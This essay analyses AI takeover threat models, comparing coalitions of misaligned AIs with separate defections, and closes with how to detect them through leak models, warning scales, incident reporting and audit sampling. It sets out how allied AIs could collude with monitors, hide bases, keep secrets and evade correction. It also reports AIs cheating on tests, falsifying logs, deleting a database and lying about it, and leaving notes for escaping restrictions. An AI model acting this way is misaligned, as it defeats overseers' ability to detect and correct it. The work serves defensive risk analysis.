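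Rival AIs might also be unable to trust each other. In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that power-seeking AIs may fight even when a bargain would leave both sides better off. They draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that bargaining can fail if each side has a reason to misrepresent its strength, or if neither can trust the other to keep the deal. If neither side can trust the other to keep a deal, a weaker AI gains little by making concessions, because the stronger one can accept them and attack anyway.

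Very capable AIs might still manage to form a coalition. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, a misaligned American AI called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The leading Chinese AI, which is also misaligned, allies with the copy. They merge into one system, with both working throughout the Chinese company, so neither has to rely on the other's promises.

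People could try to offer a member of an alliance of misaligned AIs a better deal, perhaps money or legal rights in exchange for exposing the others. They could back the offer with contracts and courts, whereas an AI that proposes to overthrow the law can't use the law to guarantee a deal. But somebody would have to make the offer in time, and the AI would have to believe it.

### Three hundred million copies

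In his 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that a coalition of AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thought they could do this even if they were no cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them.

His example assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy of it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for

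$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would still be about 30 million.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and sets aside why they would. He argues that it then doesn't help for many companies and governments to each have their own AIs, because the outcome depends on the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans. This argument is much weaker without the assumption, because people never have to face 300 million AIs as one force if each AI pursues its own aims.

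He also expected scattered incidents in which AIs are caught stealing, lying or exploiting security holes, but he didn't think these would lead the world to stop using AI. The dangerous AIs in his scenario mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together, just as revolutionaries avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. In uncoordinated resistance, the scattered incidents are the danger, so people's ability to keep up with them matters much more.

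### Concentration and timing

A formula that the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War gives some idea of what coordination adds. If two forces of equally good fighters can each concentrate their fire, and the larger has *A* fighters and the smaller *B*, the larger wins with

$$\sqrt{A^2-B^2}$$

fighters left. So 110 attackers who arrive together defeat 100 defenders. If the same 110 arrive in eleven groups of ten, one group after another, the defenders beat every group and still have about 94 fighters at the end.

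If the eleven groups instead strike eleven places at once, the defenders have to divide into groups of about nine and narrowly lose each fight. Separate attackers are therefore weak in this model mainly because they arrive at different times. A war or another crisis that made many AIs defect at once could make up for much of what they lose by having no common plan. Lanchester was describing battles, though, and a contest over computer networks may work differently.

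A coalition can also choose whom to recruit. Suppose three AI monitors watch a data centre, and each independently misses 10% of attacks. An AI acting alone gets past all three once in a thousand attempts on average, while an AI allied with all three gets past them every time. This gap would be smaller if the monitors shared a blind spot, and a monitor that refused to join could expose the alliance.

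Allied AIs can also build on a first success. Karnofsky thought they would need at least one place where people could not shut them down. They might recruit humans to rent servers for them, or fake a company's records so that its servers appeared to be doing normal work. From there they could earn money, develop weapons and recruit more people, until AIs around the world could join them in an attack. An AI acting alone could also set up a base, but no other AI would defend it.

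AIs that defect separately, like the cells of a leaderless movement, have no leader or shared plan to lose. People might end a coalition's revolt by destroying its base or persuading one member to change sides, but neither would stop AIs that act separately.

This advantage is probably smaller for AIs than for people, because a recall can stop thousands of copies whether or not they have a common plan. An early defector can also make things harder for the rest. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI knowingly removes a safety check from hospital software without telling the engineers about the risk, and four patients die. The developer withdraws the AI, and the government tightens oversight of every leading AI company.

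### Are several powerful AIs safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is probably better off if many AIs survive than if one defeats all the others. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI wins, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer. They add that people might keep some influence even among mostly misaligned AIs, as small states do by joining alliances.

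Whether this works depends on how many allies people need. If there are ten AIs and each independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%. The chance that at least three are is only 7%, which is lower than the 10% chance that a single AI would be aligned. With more AIs, the aligned share is more likely to be close to 10%. Out of 100 AIs, there is a 98% chance that at least five are aligned, but only a 7% chance that at least 15 are.

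These figures assume independence. If one shared cause decides whether all the AIs are aligned, the chance is 10% however many there are.

Having several AIs creates other dangers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that people could become civilian casualties in a long conflict between AIs, and accept that one AI could be the safer gamble if such conflicts are likely enough. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which also favours a world with many AIs, concedes that the risks of such a world include the uncontrolled spread of AI-enhanced biotechnology.

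Carlsmith agrees that other AIs could stop one from dominating. Slightly weaker AIs would already be at work when the first superintelligent AI appeared. Earlier models at the same company would have spent a long time improving the company's security, and competitors' models would be advancing quickly. He also finds it unclear how much of an advantage superintelligence would give one AI over large numbers of fast AIs that are only somewhat better than people.

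However, he thinks this makes the other forms of vulnerability much harder to avoid. Restricting a superintelligent AI will probably take a lot of work by AIs that are nearly as capable, and those AIs may be dangerous themselves. They could team up against people or each stop obeying separately, and he expects it will be hard to keep very powerful AIs from coordinating.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show that having several AIs is safer if a reasonable number of them are loyal. Carlsmith considers what happens if too few are, and his argument is a good reason to measure safety by the number of loyal AIs rather than the total number.

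### Who would hold power afterwards

If a single AI took over, its aims would decide the future, whereas a winning coalition would divide power according to the bargain its members had struck. People might get a share if an AI that represented them took part.

The fictional scenario ends with such a bargain. Agent-4 and its ally, a Chinese AI, gain access to weapons in many countries but estimate only a 10% chance of taking over. They approach an American AI that is loyal to people and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. The Chinese AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and the United States and its allies get the last quarter. The AIs design another AI to enforce the agreement.

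The scenario illustrates that a coalition can take a great deal from people without being likely to win. The two rogue AIs get 75% of space because the loyal AI wants to avoid a war it would probably win. Separate defectors could do as much damage, but none of them could offer to end it. The terms are guesswork, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, called the sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic.

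Uncoordinated resistance doesn't have an obvious winner. Once people had lost control, the AIs might become rivals, and one of them might go on to dominate. In a simple model that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built, the first capable AI attacks the second as soon as it can, and wins if

$$T_{\text{attack}} < T_{\text{lag}} + T_{\text{defence}}$$

where the terms are the time the first AI needs to attack, how far behind it the second is, and how long the second needs to prepare a defence. If the second AI is two months behind and needs one month to prepare, the first has three months in which to attack.

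A stable balance among the AIs would therefore require them to be close in ability or good at defence. The model assumes that they can't bargain. If they could, they might form a coalition after the collapse. A commenter on Karnofsky's post thought a war between powerful AIs would be bad for people whoever won. Human wars may sometimes benefit animals, but people still have most of the power to shape the world afterwards.

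### Recovering from a breakdown no AI planned

People might at least be able to rebuild if no AI had set out to stop them, but Christiano was pessimistic about this in *What failure looks like*. He found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand a cascade of automation failures unless they had already made a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on machines that might fail. No similar breakdown has ever happened to test this judgement.

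Karnofsky considers civilisation quite robust in general, since it went through two world wars and huge changes in technology and values without seeming to come close to collapse. This is why he worried more about AIs that cooperate to defeat humanity than about unemployment or misinformation. His point is fair about the past, but the survivors of those wars could still run their own farms, factories and armies. This would be harder if AIs had been running them for decades and few people remembered how.

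Separate AIs would destroy the means of recovery only by accident, whereas a coalition could do it deliberately. Suppose people could rebuild from any one of 20 backup sites, and separate defections have an 80% chance of disabling each site. If the sites fail independently, the chance that none survives is only about 1%. A coalition that could reach every site would disable them all. Separate AIs might do the same if all 20 sites relied on the same faulty model.

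People would also have to remove the AIs faster than they spread. If 200 AIs have escaped and people remove ten a month, it takes 20 months to remove them all. If the remaining AIs also copy themselves, increasing their number by 3% a month, it takes 31 months. At 5%, they make ten new copies each month, which replace the ten that people remove, so the number never falls.

Recovery also depends on who has the weapons. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that influence-seeking AIs would end up controlling military power that humanity could not overcome, and worried that the post's wording would lead readers to think no robot armies were involved. If separate AIs did control armies, it would matter little that they hadn't planned the breakdown together. If they held only servers and bank accounts, people would have a much better chance of recovering.

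The danger also depends on how well a society can do without AI. In AI Futures Project's scenario, governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months. The economy suffers badly, but the damage is bearable partly because only 13% of that computing power had been serving outside users. A shutdown would be harder for a society that used most of its AI to run essential services.

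### Which assumptions decide the comparison

Suppose that many AIs are misaligned, which both scenarios require. The risk from a coalition is then *a* × *w* × *l*, where *a* is the chance that the AIs reach a deal, *w* the chance that they then win, and *l* the chance that people never recover. The risk from uncoordinated resistance is *o* × *h* × *u*, where *o* is the chance that enough defections are in progress when a crisis begins, *h* the chance that they add up, and *u* the chance that people never recover. The coalition is the larger risk when

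$$a > \frac{o\,h\,u}{w\,l}$$

The table uses invented values, with *w* and *h* at 50% and *l* at 90%. The values of *o* come from the earlier example of 50 serious defections a year, in which people are in danger when at least five are in progress.

| Correction time | Enough defections in progress (*o*) | Chance of a deal above which the coalition is the larger risk, if *u* is 30% | The same, if *u* is 90% |
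|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2 weeks | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| 1 month | 40% | 13% | 40% |
| 3 months | 99.5% | 33% | 99.5% |

If people correct defections within a week, the coalition is the larger risk even if a deal is very unlikely. If correction takes three months and people can't recover from an unplanned breakdown, uncoordinated resistance is the larger risk unless a deal is almost certain. Between these cases, the answer depends heavily on whether people can recover, which is the assumption with the least evidence.

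Multiplying the chances also assumes they are independent, an assumption Dung and Mai warn against when people rely on several safeguards at once. A war could make AIs defect together and make recovery harder. With a correction time of one month and *u* at 30%, the chance of both problems is 12% if they are independent, but it could be as high as 30% if the same crises cause both. In that case, the coalition would be the larger risk only if the chance of a deal were above 33%, compared with 13% if the problems are independent.

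Other assumptions make a coalition more dangerous by comparison. A coalition may need fewer misaligned AIs than uncoordinated resistance does. If its minimum number were reached twice as often, every threshold in the table would halve. Similar AIs are also the most likely to join forces, so *a* is likely to be high in a world where many AIs share a flaw.

Faster correction reduces the risk from uncoordinated resistance much more than the risk from a coalition. In this example, cutting the correction time from a month to a week makes *o* more than a hundred times smaller. A coalition would also have less time to establish a base, but it could respond by staying hidden until its members were ready to act together.

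## How easily each scenario would be noticed

A coalition that stays hidden until it is ready has to keep a secret, and each new member could reveal it. Unless the members can predict one another very well, they also have to communicate, and their messages leave records. AIs that resist separately have no shared secret to reveal, but they also have no allies to hide their attempts, so people will see some of them fail.

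### Grimes's leak model

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long groups of people can keep a secret. He assumed that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, exposes the whole plot, and that each person has the same small chance *p* of leaking in a year. If *N* people know the secret, the chance that it comes out within *t* years is

$$L = 1-e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)}$$

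where 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year.

He estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders revealed: internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He also deliberately counted far more people than probably knew, which lowers *p* and so favors the conspirators. The NSA case, with 30,000 people over six years, gives about four leaks a year per million people. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives a rate 60 times higher.

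At the lowest rate, a group must have fewer than about 2,500 members to keep its chance of exposure under 5% over five years, and fewer than about 500 over 25 years. At the FBI rate, the five-year limit is about 42 members.

The formula works only if the group stays the same size. A reader of the journal, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, noticed that the curves for shrinking groups eventually fell, as if a secret that had come out could become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over time instead:

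$$L = 1-e^{-\int_0^t \left(1-(1-p)^{N(s)}\right)ds}$$

A coalition that grows steadily from zero to 1,000 members over a year runs about the same risk of being noticed as one that has 500 members all year.

The corrected model still never puts the chance of exposure within a year above 63%, however many people know, because its yearly chance of a leak cannot exceed 1. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) measured time in weeks and found that a secret shared by two million telecoms workers would have a 95% chance of coming out within 20 weeks. The yearly version takes about three years to reach the same chance. The simpler formula 1 − *e*^(−*pNt*) avoids the problem and gives nearly the same results for small groups.

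### Do conspiracies tend to fail?

Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that the estimate is based on three conspiracies that were all exposed. Nobody can count the conspiracies that stayed secret, so the true leak rate may be much lower. The three cases also have little in common, and he cites the philosopher M Dentith's point that the people who revealed them were not conspirators. Edward Snowden, for example, discovered the NSA's surveillance and disclosed it.

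Hagen also thinks Grimes counted far too many conspirators. To test the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, Grimes assumed that all 411,000 of its employees at the time knew, but a few hundred might have been enough. Overcounting also makes *p* too low, though, which weakens the objection. At the NSA rate, a secret known to 300 people has about a 6% chance of coming out in 50 years. But if only 1% of the NSA's staff knew about the surveillance, each of them was about a hundred times more likely to leak than Grimes estimated, and the chance rises to more than 99%.

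A better objection is that a plot only has to stay secret until it succeeds. At the NSA rate, a plot involving 100,000 people would have only about a 3% chance of being exposed in a month. A coalition of AIs that acted within weeks of forming might not need to be good at keeping secrets.

People also have to believe the leak. Hagen mentions Lloyd Jowers, who confessed to a small part in the killing of Martin Luther King. A civil jury accepted the claim, but the government dismissed it and the press paid little attention. Hagen uses the case to show that a confession may not settle anything, without arguing that this one was true. An AI that reported a plot by other AIs could easily seem to be making it up.

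### Would AIs keep a secret better?

The leak model assumes that each member leaks independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. If 1,000 unrelated AIs each have a 0.1% chance of revealing a plot, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If they are copies that all respond alike, it could be as low as 0.1%. Consistent with this, investigators found that none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had alerted anyone.

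Investigators could read the AIs' messages afterwards. Human conspirators can avoid writing anything down, but AIs that coordinate through their developer's computers usually leave a record, which helps only if somebody reads it in time.

AIs that coordinate by anticipating one another would leave no messages to discover. People would have to find the coalition by testing its members or by noticing that monitors were approving actions they should have blocked.

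### Three hundred separate defectors

Suppose 300 AIs defect separately, and people have an independent 1% chance of catching each one. The chance that they catch at least one is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$$

On average, three of the 300 cases are caught and the other 297, or 99%, are missed. People would almost certainly learn that some AIs were misbehaving, but they could not tell from the three cases how many more there were. Lone human attackers often give themselves away by telling someone beforehand, but an AI that hides a failed check has no reason to tell anyone.

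If the 300 were a coalition and any caught member exposed the rest, people would have a 95% chance of uncovering all of them. If a caught member exposed the others only half the time, the chance would be 78%. But a coalition might need far fewer members, and with ten, people would have about a 10% chance of catching any of them.

When people catch one AI resisting on its own, how much they learn about the others depends on how many share its flaw. The table assumes that when people catch an AI, they identify its flaw and withdraw every AI that has it.

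| Flaws among the 300 defectors | Chance of discovering any given flaw | Defectors stopped on average |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw shared by all 300 | 95% | 285 |
| Three flaws, 100 AIs each | 63% | 190 |
| Ten flaws, 30 AIs each | 26% | 78 |
| 300 unrelated flaws | 1% | 3 |

In every row, people have the same 95% chance of catching at least one defecting AI. Correlated misalignment makes large numbers of defections more likely, but it also makes catching a single AI much more useful.

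This advantage shrinks if the AIs share a way of hiding as well as a flaw. Suppose there is a 1% chance that monitors can detect the shared method and catch all 300, and a 99% chance that they catch none. They still catch three on average, but people will almost certainly see nothing.

### Training against visible failures

A developer who catches an AI misbehaving will have an obvious response, which is to train it not to do so again, but this may remove the evidence without removing the problem. In his 2023 talk, Christiano described a range of ways an AI could cheat to get a high score. It might flatter the people who rate it, write code that fools their tests, falsify logs, or tamper with a server so that nobody can work out what went wrong. In the most extreme case, AIs disempower people so that nobody can correct the score later.

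If people eventually notice and penalise everything short of that last step, an AI that wants a high score would be making a mistake by taking smaller steps. Christiano therefore thought it fairly likely that people would not see misbehaviour grow steadily worse. An AI might make a few small mistakes and then stop once it learned that people were checking more carefully, even if its aims had not changed. He said that training on such failures risked "overfitting to the problems you're able to correct".

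Developers could get better evidence by keeping one detection method out of training. Suppose two methods each find 100 cases a month, with no overlap, and a developer trains the model only on the cases from method A. If both counts fall to 10, the model has probably improved in general. If A's count falls to 10 and B's stays near 100, the model has mostly learned to avoid A. The comparison stops working once the developer trains on B's cases too, as it would be tempted to do after a serious incident.

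### Warning shots

A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. Christiano doubted that mild ones would be enough. He thought that if a language model threatened to murder a user's family, people would not give up on language models. The danger would be obvious if AIs took over a country, but he would be surprised if that happened first. He thought it much more likely that an AI would do something like wreck a server, which people could more easily dismiss.

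*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. The attack was far more dramatic than a wrecked server, and OpenAI withdrew the model involved, but the public kept using AI. This is close to what Christiano expected, though one case can't show how people would respond to something worse.

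### The Institute's warning levels

People may respond faster if they have already agreed on what counts as serious. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed its warning levels in February 2026 partly for this reason. It borrowed the method from military intelligence, which developed it during the Cold War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. In this method, an indicator is a sign to watch for, and an indication is evidence that the sign has appeared.

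The Institute lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that only looked right in training, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Its levels depend on where these appear and how often.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
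| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in one system, or signs that become more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

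The Institute takes no position on the current level, and its criteria are hard to apply. One of its examples is a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, despite instructions to change nothing. The assistant then created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The Institute finds deception, self-preservation and scheming in this behaviour. If three indicators in one case are enough for level 4, the world reached it in 2025 through an incident that people quickly contained, but the case falls well short if level 4 also requires widespread incidents. Both readings are possible because the Institute joins some of its criteria with "and/or".

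The scale fits uncoordinated resistance better than it fits a coalition. Separate defections would probably move the world up through the levels, and people would recognise a pattern at roughly level 3. A coalition that was waiting for a good time to act might cause few incidents in real use, so the world could go from level 2 to level 5 with little in between. The Institute warns that the dangerous systems may already be widely used by level 4.

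### Incidents that stay inside laboratories

Any such scale also depends on people outside the AI companies hearing about incidents. CNAS reports that after the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI employee told *Time* that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". CNAS also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal restrictions. It is unclear whether the notes were related to the attack.

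Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, gave a likely reason why companies don't report some incidents. They face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders, so those that affect only their own systems can stay hidden. The public may see only "the tip of the iceberg". A few accounts from employees and journalists can't establish how many incidents remain hidden, but companies do have an incentive not to disclose them, and it is strongest for the models that outsiders know least about. CNAS reports that in early 2026 the models companies used internally were about two months ahead of the ones they sold.

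When companies keep incidents secret, one insider might expose most of a coalition, but an insider who reveals an uncoordinated defection exposes only that case, and somebody still has to connect it with similar cases elsewhere.

### From incidents to a pattern

Noticing incidents is much easier than recognising that they have a common cause. CNAS reports that METR found cheating in at least one in six successful attempts at its hardest tasks. When cheating is this common, a company that finds another case has little reason to treat it as unusual.

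Suppose ten companies each expect three cases a year of an AI hiding a failed check, all from unrelated causes. A new flaw shared by all their models then raises the number to five at each company. Five cases give a single company no reason for alarm, because chance alone would produce at least that many in about 18% of years. Together, though, the companies have 50 cases when they expected 30, which chance would produce only about once in 2,000 years. Seeing this pattern requires the records of all ten companies, and each company has seen only its own incidents.

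The companies would need to report minor incidents as well as serious ones, describe them in the same terms, and include incidents involving models they use only internally. They would also have to report how much work their AIs did, which the Loss of Control Observatory's counts don't include.

CNAS recommends mandatory reporting that covers internal models. It also wants companies to describe their monitoring, because a company that doesn't look for defections won't find any to report. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require companies to disclose significant risks and incidents. Somebody in government would then have to analyse the reports. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be a natural choice, but it has about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for the UK's AI Security Institute.

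Random sampling would reveal the scale of the problem more directly. Suppose the 300 defectors are among 10,000 copies of a model, and auditors examine the work of 100 randomly chosen copies thoroughly enough to catch any defector. They would find three on average and have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Ordinary monitoring also caught three, but from three in a random sample of 100, the auditors can estimate that about 3% of all copies are defecting. The sample is small, so the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 850, but even 60 would be a pattern. If the auditors missed half the defectors they examined, their chance of finding any would fall to 78%.

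One round of sampling soon goes out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology's working group expects fixed tests to be insufficient for the next generation of AI and calls for continuous monitoring after release. Auditors who drew a new sample every month could see whether the rate was rising and compare it with the number of incidents companies reported. If the sampled rate held steady while reports fell, they would know the reports had become less complete.

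Sampling ordinary work would be much less effective against a coalition waiting to rebel. If all 10,000 copies behaved perfectly until they rebelled, the auditors would find 100 clean records, just as they would if every copy were loyal. They would need evidence of what the model would do if it expected to win, and tests may not provide it if the model recognises them.
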